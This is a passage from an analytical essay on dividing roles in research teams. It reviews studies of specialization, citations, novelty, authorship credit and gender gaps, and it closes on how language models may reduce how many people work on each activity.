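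That is about how long it now takes for half of a cohort to stop publishing in the fields that Milojević and colleagues studied. A lead who expects a student to leave after two or three projects will save time by writing the design herself, even if training the student would benefit both of them over a longer period. A student who learns to choose problems takes that skill to the next job, so another team gets much of the benefit. In alignment research, where experienced leads are scarce, the field may gain from training that takes more of a lead's time than it saves.

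## What splitting roles does to output and quality

Whether splitting roles helps a team depends on what its lead wants, which might be more papers per person, faster projects, more citations, or more novel results. A lead who designs every study herself may get more papers out of her team this year, but they may be less original than papers her students helped plan.

Splitting roles can finish a project sooner but lower output per hour. In a made-up example, one person would need 600 hours, or 15 weeks, to complete a project. Three people who split it might need 220 hours each, including 20 for coordination. They would finish in five and a half weeks, but the project would take 660 hours in total, so output per hour would fall by 9%. A lead racing a competitor would accept the extra hours, but one with a tight salary budget might not.

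There is little evidence on speed, because published papers seldom include the date work began. On the other three outcomes, many studies only count authors, which shows what happens in larger teams but not in teams that divide their work more. A few also measure who does what, mostly in biology and medicine.

### Citations before and after accounting for team size

Haeussler and Sauermann compared the division of labor on the *PLOS ONE* papers in their sample with the citations those papers had received by October 2014, controlling for field, publication month, the number of institutions, and the members' earlier publications and citations. Before they also controlled for team size, papers from teams with more divided labor had more citations, about 2.4% more when the average member's share of activities was 10 percentage points lower. Among teams of the same size, the same 10-point difference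 went with about 1.5% fewer citations. The coefficients on the average share are −0.234 and +0.155, with the logarithm of citations as the outcome, and both are significant at the 1% level.

Invented numbers show how the sign can reverse:

| | Little division of labor | Much division of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Small teams | 12 citations (80 papers) | 10 citations (20 papers) |
| Large teams | 24 citations (20 papers) | 20 citations (80 papers) |
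| All teams | 14.4 citations | 18 citations |

Among both small and large teams, the papers with little division of labor have more citations. Yet the papers with much division of labor have more citations overall, because most of them come from large teams, which get more citations for other reasons. Large teams may, for instance, run bigger projects or have more people who present the work and cite it later.

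The right comparison depends on the decision. If the lab head in the cancer study already has her six people, she should compare teams of the same size. But if splitting the work makes a 15-person project possible, part of the benefit comes from the larger size, and comparing teams of the same size leaves that part out. Neither comparison accounts for how many people share the result. If the small teams in the table have three members and the large ones 12, the small teams get more citations per member in both columns.

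The effect is also small, since 1.5% is less than half a citation for a paper with the sample's average of about 24. The members' track records matter far more. Doubling the average citations of their earlier papers is associated with roughly a third more citations for the new one. Haeussler and Sauermann found no significant difference in the link between division of labor and citations for novel fields or interdisciplinary projects.

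### Which activities gain from wider participation

With team size held fixed, teams with more generalists had more citations. Having more specialists, rather than more people who fell between specialist and generalist, made no significant difference to citations.

Wider participation brought a significant gain in citations for only two activities, writing and experiments. A paper had about 1.2% more citations when the share of members who helped write it was 10 percentage points higher, and 0.8% more when the share who helped with experiments was 10 points higher. Involving more people in conceiving the study, analyzing the data or supplying materials made no significant difference.

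The gain from sharing the writing seems to depend on who joins in. Haeussler and Sauermann split each team at its median by citations to members' earlier papers. If all of the more-cited members helped write, the paper had about 17% more citations than if none did. Having all of the less-cited members help write, rather than none, was associated with about 5% fewer citations. Having all of the more-cited members take part in experiments was associated with about 5% more, but this association disappeared when the researchers split teams by members' number of earlier papers instead. The increase associated with writing was still about 11% under that split.

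Haeussler and Sauermann suggest that accomplished people may be better at spotting an unexpected result at the bench or at bringing out the most important findings in a paper. But they warn that such people may simply get more involved in projects that look promising. The lab head in the cancer study might rewrite the introduction because the effect is strong, and such a paper would have attracted citations anyway. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

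### When lab heads do experiments

Shibayama, Baba and Walsh (2013) examine both citations and papers per person in Japanese biology laboratories in *Adaptating Organization in Science*. They sent questionnaires to 900 lab heads in 2010 and received 396 replies. They analyzed the 309 laboratories that had at least one PhD student and one junior researcher, a category that includes postdocs and junior faculty. The lab heads reported whether people of each rank played no role, a supporting role or a leading role in six tasks, from choosing a subject to writing papers.

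Only about 35% of the laboratories strictly followed the usual division of labor, in which the lab head plans and members do the experiments. Members had a leading role in planning in about a third of the laboratories, and the lab head had a leading role in experiments or analysis in about half. Some lab heads said in interviews that they still worked at the bench because they enjoyed it.

The researchers then related these roles to the laboratory's citations per staff member. They separated purely basic laboratories, which aim to advance theory and knowledge, from all the others, which they called applied. The table converts their coefficients into the approximate change in citations for one step on the three-point scale, such as from a supporting to a leading role:

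| Change in roles | Basic laboratories | Applied laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Members do more of the planning | +52% | +43% (p < 0.1) |
| Lab head does more of the experiments and analysis | +59% | −32% |
| Lab head does more of the writing and members do less | +59% (p < 0.1) | +16% (not significant) |

The clearest difference between basic and applied laboratories is that bench work by the lab head was associated with more citations in basic ones and fewer in applied ones. Shibayama and colleagues explain this by how predictable the research is. In basic research, a surprising result can change the plan, and a lab head at the bench may notice it before a student dismisses it as a mistake. One interviewee said that lab heads who only manage sometimes misread results and give silly instructions, which members often have to follow. In applied research, the plan is more likely to hold, so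 the lab head's time may be better spent on other work.

This partly agrees with Haeussler and Sauermann's results. In both studies, papers did better when experienced people helped write them, and there are signs that experienced people can be useful at the bench. But generalists aren't equally useful everywhere. In the basic laboratories, sharing the planning went with more citations, but so did leaving the writing to the lab head.

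Papers per person followed a similar pattern in basic laboratories. In applied laboratories, teams whose members did more of the planning tended to receive more citations but not to publish more papers, so judging a team by its paper count could lead to a different conclusion than judging it by its citations.

The results also depended on how experienced the members were. In about 20% of the laboratories, junior researchers had a leading role in planning but PhD students didn't. These laboratories were more productive than those where neither group had a leading role. In laboratories doing basic research, giving PhD students a leading role as well brought no further gain and may have done some harm. In applied laboratories, productivity was highest when both groups had a leading role. Shibayama and colleagues suspect that people learn to plan applied research sooner than basic research.

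In a survey of biologists, lab heads who let members plan also tended to monitor their PhD students frequently, especially in basic research. The survey can't establish whether alignment research works the same way, but if it does, letting juniors choose the next experiment in an exploratory project might improve the work without saving the lead much time.

The productivity measure divides citations by the number of lab heads and junior researchers, and leaves out PhD students and technicians. The average laboratory in the survey had 4.2 people in the first group and 3.9 in the second, so a laboratory with many students could look productive simply because the measure didn't count their labor.

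Cause and effect are also uncertain. The papers date from 2007 to 2011, and most of that period came before the survey. A lab head whose group had published well may have felt free to let postdocs choose their own topics, and may also have had better postdocs. In laboratories at less prestigious universities, the gain from letting members plan was not significant, which suggests that members' ability matters. Shibayama and colleagues accounted for lab heads' early citations, budgets and research time, but used only the university's prestige as a proxy for members' ability.

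The version published in 2015, *Organizational design of University laboratories*, reaches the same broad conclusion that overlapping roles are more productive in basic research and strict separation in applied research. It adds that the most productive arrangement may conflict with training future scientists. In the earlier version, the citation results for applied research support strict separation only for the lab head's bench work, since members' planning had a positive sign there too.

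### Novelty, bureaucracy and mistakes

Citations are a poor measure of novelty, because a useful but conventional paper can attract many of them and a very original one may be hard for others to use. In *Creativity in scientific teams*, Lee, Walsh and Wang (2014) therefore measured novelty and impact separately. They combined a large survey of scientific projects with data on the resulting papers. They counted a paper as more novel if its references combined journals rarely cited together, and as high-impact if it became one of the most cited papers.

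The survey covered team size, variety in members' fields and variety in their tasks. Task variety is high if a team contains many kinds of specialist and its members are spread fairly evenly among them. For example, a team of two experimenters, two statisticians and two programmers has a good deal of task variety, while a team of six people who all describe themselves as experimenters has none. This differs from Haeussler and Sauermann's measure, which falls when each member takes on fewer activities, even if all members take on the same ones.

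Lee and colleagues found that a paper's novelty first rose with team size and then fell, but the chance of it being highly cited kept rising. The pattern for novelty was largely due to the variety of fields and tasks on the team. This suggests that extra people make a paper more novel mainly when they bring a new field or task, since another person in the same role may not know much that the others don't. Variety had no direct effect on impact once the researchers accounted for novelty, so any citation benefit from a varied team would have to come through the novelty of its work.

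A lead who wants an original result should therefore care about whom she adds to the team, and one who wants citations may gain from a larger team even if it is less original. Haeussler and Sauermann found that teams that divide their work more get slightly fewer citations than other teams of the same size. The findings are compatible because the studies measure different kinds of specialization and different outcomes. Lee and colleagues' results are correlations, and a team with an unusual idea may recruit people from several fields because the idea requires them.

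Larger teams may also lose creativity through the rules they need to function. The survey in *The bureaucratization of science* linked larger projects to a more bureaucratic structure, with each additional member making less difference than the one before. Going from five members to ten should thus change how a team works more than going from 15 to 20. Interdisciplinarity and task interdependence have separate effects on this structure. Because size and structure change together, a study that only counts authors can't separate the effects of having more people from those of working more formally.

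Citations and novelty don't measure whether a paper is correct. In *Pathogenic organization in science*, Walsh, Lee and Tang (2019) examine division of labor in connection with retractions and argue that it may contribute to misconduct and error. In the cancer study, the statistician couldn't have known about a contaminated dish unless the student mentioned it, and the student might not have noticed a wrong assumption in the model, so both could have done careful work on a paper that was wrong. Citations wouldn't reveal the problem, at least until someone tried to repeat the experiment.

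### Who fills the roles

The studies discussed so far observed teams that had formed on their own. In *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams*, Boudreau and Kaushik (2024) instead randomly assigned 872 adults to 218 teams of four and gave each team three weeks to design an information technology product. The participants came from fields such as business, computer science, engineering, law and the humanities. Executives scored the designs for quality, commercial potential and novelty.

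Boudreau and Kaushik wanted to compare three reasons why a mix of knowledge might matter:

- *Recombination*: people from different fields combine ideas that nobody in a single field would have combined.
- *Specialized labor*: each part of the problem goes to someone with the relevant training.
- *Social processes*: people from the same field form subgroups, which affect how the team communicates and makes decisions.

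Teams with a moderate mix of fields produced the best designs. The most successful had two members from one relevant field and two from another, such as two engineers and two designers. Having only one person from a field made no detectable difference. The researchers' model of team composition explained almost a quarter of the variation in performance. They attribute 54% of that explained variation to subgroups and about 6% to diversity itself.

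Subgroups helped only if their members had relevant training, in business, computer science, design or engineering. In a team of four, using one of the three mechanisms can also leave less room for the others. For example, a second engineer creates a subgroup but takes the place of someone who could have brought another kind of knowledge.

Boudreau and Kaushik can make a causal claim about the mix of fields because they assigned people at random, so better teams couldn't have chosen a better mix. Their claim about the reasons is weaker, since they didn't randomly assign how members worked together. Two engineers might do better than one because they get along, or because they check each other's calculations, which depends more on skill than on social identity. The experiment gives some support to the social explanation, because teams with equal numbers of men and women also did better, even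 though gender balance doesn't add a second engineer to check calculations.

The experiment provides less evidence about the division of activities, because the researchers chose team members with different knowledge but did not assign them roles. A team of two engineers and two designers could split the work however it liked. The product design task also lasted only three weeks, which left little time for the kind of surprises that emerge slowly in research.

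*The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, December 2025) used contribution statements to sort team members on more than 130,000 PLOS papers into leadership and support roles. The study, which did not use random assignment, then compared the gender mix in each group with the paper's citations over five years.

In both leadership and support groups, citations were highest at a moderate level of gender diversity. Yet the teams with the most citations had only women in leadership roles and only men in support roles. These findings are compatible because all-male and all-female groups both have zero gender diversity, so all-female leadership groups could do very well even if single-gender groups as a whole do worse than mixed ones.

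More gender-diverse leadership was associated with fewer citations in small teams, but there was no significant association in large ones. Teams with more diverse support groups had more citations at any size. Zhao and colleagues suggest that conflict between leaders may do more damage in a small team. However, a leadership group of one person always has zero diversity, so the diversity measure partly reflects the number of leaders. Some of the disadvantage for small teams with mixed leadership might therefore come from having more than one leader rather than from gender.

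Picking leaders by gender on this evidence would be a mistake. If women have to meet a higher standard to lead a project, those who lead one will on average be stronger researchers, and their papers would attract more citations even if the gender mix had no effect. Zhao and colleagues also infer gender from first names, which introduces some errors. Earlier studies of whole teams disagree on the direction of the effect. One that Zhao and colleagues cite found 34% more citations for mixed-gender teams, and another, of more than 25,000 management papers, found no significant effect.

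### Why small and large studies disagree

Cummings (2018), in a review in *Science Policy Research Report*, describes a puzzle in the research on team size. Studies of dozens or hundreds of teams mostly find that larger teams coordinate worse. Members meet less often, share less knowledge and have more misunderstandings. But studies of thousands or millions of teams mostly find that larger teams perform better, with more papers, patents and citations.

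Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measure. Small studies often ask people how well they work together, while large studies count what teams produce. Both findings can be correct if extra people contribute more than coordination takes away, as in Becker and Murphy's model. Most of the large studies also measure a team's total output. Cummings gives the example of a funder who can spend its last $1.5 million on either one team of 15 or three teams of five. If the large team publishes twice as many papers as each small one, it is more productive by that measure, but the three small teams together publish 50% more.

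Selection may also account for some of the difference. Studies that identify a team by the names on a paper leave out every team that never published. Suppose that 100 large and 100 small teams each start a project. Coordination problems stop 60 of the large teams, and the other 40 publish one paper each, with an average of 30 citations. Of the small teams, 80 publish one paper each, with an average of 20 citations. Large teams do better if only published papers are counted, but across all the teams that started, the average is 12 citations for large teams and 16 for small ones.

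These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how strong this bias is. The number of authors can also differ from the size of the team. Cummings points out that a paper with five authors might have involved nine people if some left and others replaced them. He found no randomized trial of the effect of team size on how well scientists work together or perform.

### What an experiment on roles would have to vary

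An experiment on role assignment would need teams with comparable people and sizes, and would change only who does what. For example, each team could have one experienced lead and three juniors. One coin toss would decide whether the juniors help plan the study, and a second would decide whether the lead takes part in the experiments and analysis, giving four possible arrangements.

A study should test every arrangement in both predictable and exploratory projects, because the Japanese results suggest that the best arrangement differs between them. A project might count as predictable if the method already exists and the lead can describe in advance what each possible result would mean. Researchers would have to classify projects before assigning roles. Otherwise, they might call a project exploratory because its plan had failed.

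Experiments on dividing work also need to vary the number of people doing an activity separately from their experience. If a paper improves when the lead joins two juniors in writing it, the cause could be the extra writer or the lead's experience. To tell these apart, some teams would need one experienced writer, some three juniors, and others a mixture of experienced and junior writers. Repeating the experiment with larger teams would show whether the best way to divide the work changes with team size.

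Citations would be an impractical outcome measure for comparing team arrangements. In Haeussler and Sauermann's sample, raising the average share of activities from 30% to 90% at a fixed team size would correspond to about 10% more citations. Citations vary so much between papers that a simple comparison would need roughly 2,400 teams per arrangement to detect that difference reliably. Experts who don't know how each team divided its work could score the projects as soon as they ended, and this would probably require fewer teams.

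To measure speed and output per person, the experiment would have to record start dates and everyone's hours, including those of non-authors. It would also have to include teams that gave up, and count each team under its assigned arrangement even if members later swapped roles. Otherwise, teams that ran into trouble under a bad arrangement could give up or swap roles, and the teams that stayed with it would make it look better than it was.

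Cummings proposes a different experiment. A funder would randomly assign proposals to panels that either do or don't evaluate team size and plans for integrating the work. This could show whether such evaluation improves results, but not which roles people should have. To test that, a funder would have to randomly assign part of how each team divides its work, and many team leads might refuse this for a project lasting several years. Shorter projects would be easier to arrange, but they would understate the value of letting junior members plan, because the benefits may take several projects to appear.

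## How splitting roles changes who gets credit

A lead who knew the best way to divide a project would still need people to accept their roles, and most of them would want to know what credit each role brings. Kiermer and colleagues (2026), in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, call authorship the "primary currency of academic credit". A paper looks the same on the CV of the person who chose the question and the person who counted cells for a month, so readers have to guess how much credit each author deserves.

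### Author order

In biology and medicine, where the lab head is usually listed last, the first and last authors tend to get more credit than the people in between. In psychology, according to Schroter (2020), the first author takes responsibility for the publication and the others follow in order of contribution. The last author of a psychology paper may be the person who contributed least, so a psychologist reading a biology paper could badly underestimate the lab head's contribution.

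Alphabetical author order doesn't show who contributed what. Some teams use signals other than author order. Biomedical papers increasingly name joint first authors, as Larivière and colleagues note, and in some fields the corresponding author, who handles communication with the journal, gets extra recognition.

### Full and fractional counting

Evaluators who compare many researchers often count papers and citations without considering author order. Full counting gives every author credit for the whole paper. Fractional counting divides the credit, usually giving each of $n$ authors $1/n$.

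Suppose the pathologist in the cancer study prefers to be thanked in the acknowledgments, so the authors are the postdoc, the doctoral student, the technician, the statistician and the lab head. The paper receives 40 citations.

| | Full counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|
| Papers credited to each author | 1 | 0.2 |
| Citations credited to each author | 40 | 8 |
| Papers credited to all five together | 5 | 1 |
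| Citations credited to all five together | 200 | 40 |

Full counting counts a five-author paper five times, so a field can appear more productive just because its author lists have grown. In an extreme case, a 2015 physics paper listed more than 5,000 authors. Social Science Space (2020) reports that Clarivate, the company behind the Web of Science citation database, has argued that fractional counting of citations should become the norm as such papers become more common.

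The counting rule can change who ranks higher. Under full counting, where each author gets one credit per paper, a technician with ten five-author papers gets 10 credits and a theorist with five two-author papers gets 5. Under fractional counting, where coauthors split one credit equally, the technician gets 2 and the theorist gets 2.5. Members of larger teams specialize more, so fractional counting tends to reduce specialists' credit the most. Both rules give a postdoc and a technician on the same paper equal credit.

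### How well author order predicts contributions

In *Authorship and contribution disclosures* (2017), Sauermann and Haeussler used contribution statements from about 12,000 articles to test what author order reveals about contributions. Author order and contribution statements often don't match, according to Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing*. The University of Passau's *Whose name comes first?* reports that the risk of a wrong inference rises with team size and is higher for certain types of authors.

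Larger teams have more middle authors, which probably explains much of the problem. On a paper with 15 authors, a reader who knows the biology convention can make a reasonable guess about what two of them did. The other 13 probably did less, but the order doesn't show which of them ran the statistics. Even the prominent places are ambiguous, because some teams give them for mainly empirical work and others for mainly conceptual work. Sauermann and Haeussler suggest that different contributions matter most on different projects. If removing the gene was the hardest part of the cancer study, the postdoc may be first author more for that than for her share of the planning.

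Contribution statements have the opposite weakness, because they describe the type of work but say little about its amount or importance.

Sauermann and Haeussler also surveyed more than 6,000 corresponding authors. Respondents said contribution statements helped them learn which skills each person brought to a paper, but they still used author order to judge how much each person did and who deserved most of the credit. Only a minority found the statements more useful than author order. Junior researchers cared more about the statements than senior researchers did. Some respondents wanted journals to require more detail, while others feared this would hurt teamwork.

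These opinions partly reflect how poor contribution statements were at the time. Of ten prominent journals, only two offered a standard template and only one required authors to specify levels of contribution. CRediT has since made the categories more uniform, but evaluators who want to know how much each person did still have reason to look at author order.

### Who qualifies as an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) first published authorship requirements in 1988. Under the current version, ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, every author must meet four criteria:

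1. Contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting the data.
2. Draft the paper or review it critically for important intellectual content.
3. Approve the final version.
4. Agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that someone properly investigates and resolves questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

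A pure specialist can easily fail to qualify for authorship, since the criteria require a part in both the research and the manuscript. The technician in the cancer study meets the first criterion by producing data, but if she never comments on the draft, she fails the second. Someone who only polishes the text fails the first. If the old PLOS form is complete, anyone listed with a single activity falls short, and so does the doctoral student, who performed experiments and analyzed data but had no part in the manuscript.

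Many biomedical teams appear to break these rules. In Haeussler and Sauermann's data, only 32% of members of 20-person teams helped write the paper, so about two-thirds fail the second criterion if we take the form literally. In the 87,002 PLOS papers Larivière and colleagues studied, 45.5% of author listings included writing. Violations are probably less common than these figures suggest, because some authors who read a draft carefully and suggested changes won't have counted that as writing.

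The ICMJE says that everyone who meets the first criterion should have the chance to help review, draft and approve the manuscript, and that teams shouldn't use the criteria to exclude colleagues from authorship. So whether the technician qualifies depends partly on whether the lab head sends her the draft.

### Changing the rules or keeping them

One reply to these violations is that the rules no longer fit how scientists work. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* describes the criteria as "not always practical", because the contributions needed to complete a study differ by discipline, and specialist writers now help prepare many submissions. The Council prefers a recommendation by McNutt and colleagues, which it considers better at including people who made significant contributions. A looser rule might, for example, treat writing as one of several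 ways to qualify, so that months of lab work would be enough.

The argument for keeping the authorship rules is that readers also use authorship to identify who is responsible for a paper. If the statistician is responsible only for the model and the student only for the cell counts, nobody is responsible for whether the student told the statistician about a contaminated dish. Divided teams are most likely to miss errors made when work passes from one person to another, so specialization makes responsibility for the whole paper more important.

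The technician can also meet the fourth criterion without checking the statistics herself. She has to know which coauthor is responsible for them, have confidence in that person's integrity, and help make sure that someone looks into any doubts. The second criterion can be useful because, if she reads the draft, she may notice that the methods leave out which shelf of the incubator the dishes were on.

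The *BMJ* declared in 1997 that authorship was dying, but it has since settled on a compromise. BMJ's *Authorship and contributorship* requires authors to meet all four criteria, but allows the statement at the end of a paper to list people who aren't authors. This gives readers a fuller record, though it does little for a technician whose employer counts papers. If the team moved her from the author list to that statement, her citations would fall to zero, from 40 under full counting or 8 under fractional counting. Under fractional counting, each of the other four authors would gain from leaving her out, going from 8 citations to 10.

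It seems better for all authors to share responsibility for the paper and for specialists to review the draft than to exclude the specialists or let each author answer only for one part. This takes some of the lead's time, and it works only if the specialists, including technicians, read the paper before they approve it.

### Guest and ghost authors

Estimates of guest authorship depend heavily on who counts as a guest. An older estimate was 18–19% of biomedical articles. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* combines surveys that asked researchers what their coauthors had contributed and compared the answers with the authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The pooled rate from 15 surveys and 5,111 respondents is 51% (95% confidence interval 47% to 56%), with large differences between surveys.

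The half of authors who fail the criteria may include people who contributed to the work. A person who performed every experiment but never commented on the draft fails, as does a department head who added her name to a paper she hadn't read, but only the department head is a guest author in the ordinary sense. The wording of the questions also affects the result, as the two forms tried at the *Croatian Medical Journal* showed.

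Ghost authorship is harder to detect because the missing person isn't on the author list. An older estimate was that it occurred in 8–11% of articles. Some ghost authors are paid writers who may prefer to go unnamed, while others are junior researchers whom a team unfairly left out.

### Missing authors in payroll records

Researchers can use payroll records to find people who worked for a research team but never appear on its papers. *Women are credited less in science than men*, by Ross and colleagues, used records from 36 US universities to identify 128,859 people employed by 9,778 teams between 2013 and 2016. The researchers then checked who appeared on the teams' 39,426 articles and 7,675 patents. The table shows which jobs women and men held and what share of each group appeared on at least one article or patent from 2014 to 2016.

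| Job | Share of women in this job | Share of men in this job | Women ever named | Men ever named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 11.3% | 19.7% | 41.3% | 48.9% |
| Postdoc | 6.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% | 27.3% |
| Graduate student | 17.4% | 25.1% | 15.0% | 21.4% |
| Research staff | 47.8% | 28.7% | 6.6% | 11.0% |
| Undergraduate | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| **All** | 100% | 100% | 12.2% | 21.2% |

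Research staff are the largest group, but fewer than one in ten appeared on any article or patent, compared with almost half of the faculty. Contribution statements therefore leave out many of the people a university pays to do research. Some of them may have earned a place on papers published after 2016, and others may have done work that doesn't normally lead to authorship.

Women were named less often partly because more of them held staff jobs. If women and men had the same mix of jobs, the gap would shrink from 9.0 percentage points to 4.8. Just over half of the gap remains between women and men with the same job title.

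Ross and colleagues also examined each paper separately, counting everyone the team employed a year before publication as a potential author. On average, a potential author had a 3.18% chance of being named on a given article, since most members of a large team don't work on most of its papers. After the researchers accounted for job title, days worked, publication date and team, women were 13% less likely than men to be named on an article (a difference of 0.42 percentage points) and 58% less likely to be named on a patent. There was no significant gap for articles without citations, but women were about 20% less likely to be named on an article with 25 citations.

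The payroll data show job titles but not tasks. Two graduate students may have the same title while one designs studies and the other runs assays. If lab heads give women more of the work that teams don't reward with authorship, women would receive authorship less often than men even if every team applied its rules fairly. The remedy would then be to assign tasks differently. If the rules are biased, teams would instead need to change how they choose authors.

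A survey by the same researchers suggests unequal recognition is at least part of the explanation. Of 2,660 scientists who replied, 43% of women and 38% of men said a team had left them off a paper they had contributed to. Among those who gave reasons, 49% of women and 39% of men said others had underestimated their work. Men more often said their contribution hadn't justified authorship (38%, versus 25% of women).

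These answers are self-reports from fewer than a tenth of the 28,000 people contacted, all of whom had been an author at least once. They also can't be compared directly with the estimates of ghost authorship, because a scientist with 30 papers has had many chances to be left off one.

Respondents often described authorship rules as unclear and set by senior people. One woman wrote, "I did not push to be listed as an author". Others said asking for recognition had backfired.

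### When collaboration pays

Credit also affects whether people form a team. *Exploring Trade-offs in the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bikard, Murray and Gans, 2015) uses three decades of publications by 661 scientists on the MIT faculty to examine the trade-off between what a collaboration adds to the work and what each scientist gets out of it. *Scientific Teamwork* (Gans and Murray, 2016) summarizes the results.

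The researchers assumed that each scientist tries to maximize credited citations per year, minus the costs of collaborating. If credit followed the fractional rule, working with more than two coauthors would have been a mistake on average, yet the scientists kept joining such teams. The extra citations would not have made up for the smaller share of credit and the time that large collaborations took from other projects.

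One explanation is that they expected more than $1/n$ of the credit. The researchers tried rules of the form

$$s(n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{b},$$

where $s(n)$ is each author's share. Full counting corresponds to $b=0$ and fractional counting to $b=1$. The value that best explained the scientists' choices was $b=1/2$, which gives each author $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the credit. For the five-author cancer paper, that is about 45%, or 18 of its 40 citations. The five shares add up to $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2 times the paper's value.

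Such a rule can encourage collaborations that reduce the total value of the research. Suppose two scientists could each publish a paper worth 10 units alone, or one joint paper worth 16. Under fractional counting, each would get 8 units from the joint paper, so they would work separately and produce 20. Under the square-root rule, each would get $16/\sqrt{2}$, or about 11.3, so they would collaborate and produce only 16. Gans and Murray point out that, in general, shares adding up to more than the whole lead people to write together when separate papers would be more efficient.

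The scientists' behavior would make sense if credit followed the square-root rule, but hiring committees may never have used that rule. The scientists might have collaborated because they enjoyed it, or to help their students find jobs. MIT faculty are also an unusual group. Coauthors rarely get equal credit, and Gans and Murray cite the sociologist Robert Merton's observation that the better-known scientist tends to get more. A professor may therefore benefit from joining a large team on terms that don't help the technician at all.

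### Who accepts support work

Suppose a postdoc who is unusually good at removing genes can spend the next year either leading one project, which would make her first author of one paper, or removing genes for four other teams, which would make her a middle author of four. Each paper will have six authors. Helping the other teams gives her more credit under both full counting (4 papers against 1) and fractional counting (0.67 against 0.17). But if hiring committees look only for first-author papers, helping gives her no credit with them, and she should refuse even if all four teams need her.

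If she refuses, the other teams still need the work done. They may do it worse themselves or give it to people who are less able to say no. Supporting authors already stop publishing sooner than lead authors, which gives a well-informed junior researcher another reason to avoid the role. A permanent job with a salary that doesn't depend on authorship would give junior researchers less reason to avoid it.

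Gans and Murray describe a model in which readers' expectations also affect how hard people work. A senior scientist starts a project, and a junior may then contribute. An excellent result requires substantial work from both, so readers divide the credit. A merely good result could have come mainly from one of them, and readers can't tell which. If they credit the senior scientist for every such paper, the junior has a reason to work hard only when the senior has already found something promising. The junior then contributes little to the merely good papers, so readers are right to credit the senior for them. The reverse case, in which the junior gets all the credit for these papers, is also stable.

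In this model, the senior scientist can improve matters by hiring the junior first, deciding authorship at the end, and promising to name the junior only for a significant contribution. The junior's name on a paper then shows readers that the junior did important work, which gives the junior a reason to do it. Gans and Murray find that none of the other arrangements they consider would make either scientist better off without making the other worse off.

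That result depends on the senior scientist keeping the promise and judging the junior's work correctly. Respondents to Ross and colleagues' survey who lost credit at a senior author's discretion had no such guarantee. ICMJE says teams should ideally identify authors while planning the work and adjust the list as the project develops. A lead could get most of both benefits by writing down at the start which contributions will earn authorship and checking at the end who made them.

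None of these studies observed anyone turning down a role, so it is unclear how often people refuse support work because of credit. A junior researcher who is offered a specified task in alignment research may face the same choice as the postdoc, but the evidence comes from universities, and pay and promotion at a company may depend less on author lists.

### Contribution records in hiring and funding

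Better records would change these incentives only if employers and funders used them. There is little evidence that they routinely use CRediT to decide whom to hire, promote or fund. Most recent work concerns earlier steps. The UK Reproducibility Network ran a pilot on how to identify and measure the use of CRediT across institutions and publications. *The Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT) at ten* reports that support has grown but that publishers implement the taxonomy inconsistently. NISO's *Table of CRediT roles & examples* lists a 2025 paper by Partin and Hosseini on another use, resolving authorship disputes at the US National Institutes of Health. Settling such a dispute can affect a career, but it doesn't involve choosing between candidates.

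Kiermer and colleagues compared authorship guidelines from journals and research institutions and found that their recommendations vary widely. They propose transparency, credit and accountability as common principles. They also call on institutions to provide consistent guidance, resolve conflicts fairly and reform how they assess researchers. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences' Strategic Council produced the work, and its authors include the editors in chief of *Nature* and *JAMA*. Journals can require better contribution statements, but universities and funders decide whether those statements count. The call for reform in 2026 suggests that many still give them little weight, though it doesn't measure how many.

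CRediT roles are hard to use in evaluating candidates because most papers don't include them. If a candidate's 20 papers were typical of those published in 2024, only four or five would list the roles. A committee that relied on them would know a lot about some candidates and almost nothing about others.

A system that assigns credit by role would also have to decide what each role is worth. Social Science Space warned in 2020 that evaluators would start to weight citations by the role a person played. A crude version would divide the cancer paper's 40 citations among its five authors in proportion to the number of activities each performed. They have 12 entries between them on the old PLOS form, so the postdoc, with four, would get 13.3 citations and the technician, with one, would get 3.3. That is less than half of the 8 she would get from an equal split, although she may have spent more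 hours on the project than anyone else.

Once roles affect careers, people also have more reason to claim them. Social Science Space raised the question of whether CRediT might add to the unfair credit-seeking it was meant to reduce. A lab head who now leaves "formal analysis" to the statistician might start listing herself for it too. The records would then become less accurate just as committees began to trust them.

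Committees would avoid some of these problems by using contribution statements to look for particular skills rather than to calculate a score. Someone hiring a statistician could check whether a candidate had done the analysis on her papers, then ask her and a coauthor how much of it was hers.

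## How language models change who does what in a team

Most of the evidence so far comes from teams that worked without language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems can draft text, write code and explain an unfamiliar method. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama predict that people will take on fewer activities than before, even though these systems could help them take on more. For example, the doctoral student in the cancer study might use one to fit a standard statistical model alone, taking over part of the statistician's job.

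### Why people who can do more might do less

Their argument starts with the number of people an activity needs. A model supplies some of what a colleague would have supplied, so bringing in that colleague adds less. Let $f(n, C)$ be the output of an activity when $n$ team members work on it and a model gives each of them extra capabilities $C$. Bianchini and Coroama assume

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial n\,\partial C} < 0,$$

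which means that the better the model, the less one more person contributes. The team weighs that contribution against the coordination cost, as in Becker and Murphy's model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each writer after the first costs the team 2 units in coordination:

| | First writer adds | Second adds | Third adds | Fourth adds | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
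| With a model | 14 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The third writer is worth having only if the team doesn't use the language model. If the language model also cut the coordination cost to 0.5, the third writer would be worth having again, so the prediction holds only if that cost doesn't fall much.

A model can also make it easier to hand work from one activity to the next. People often join an activity only to supply a small piece of knowledge. A statistician may help with the writing because nobody else can explain the results, and a student may sit in on the analysis to explain what a column label means. If a model can document the code and turn an analysis into readable text, both can do only their own part. Fewer people then need to work across activities, and each can concentrate on what they do best, even though they could do more.

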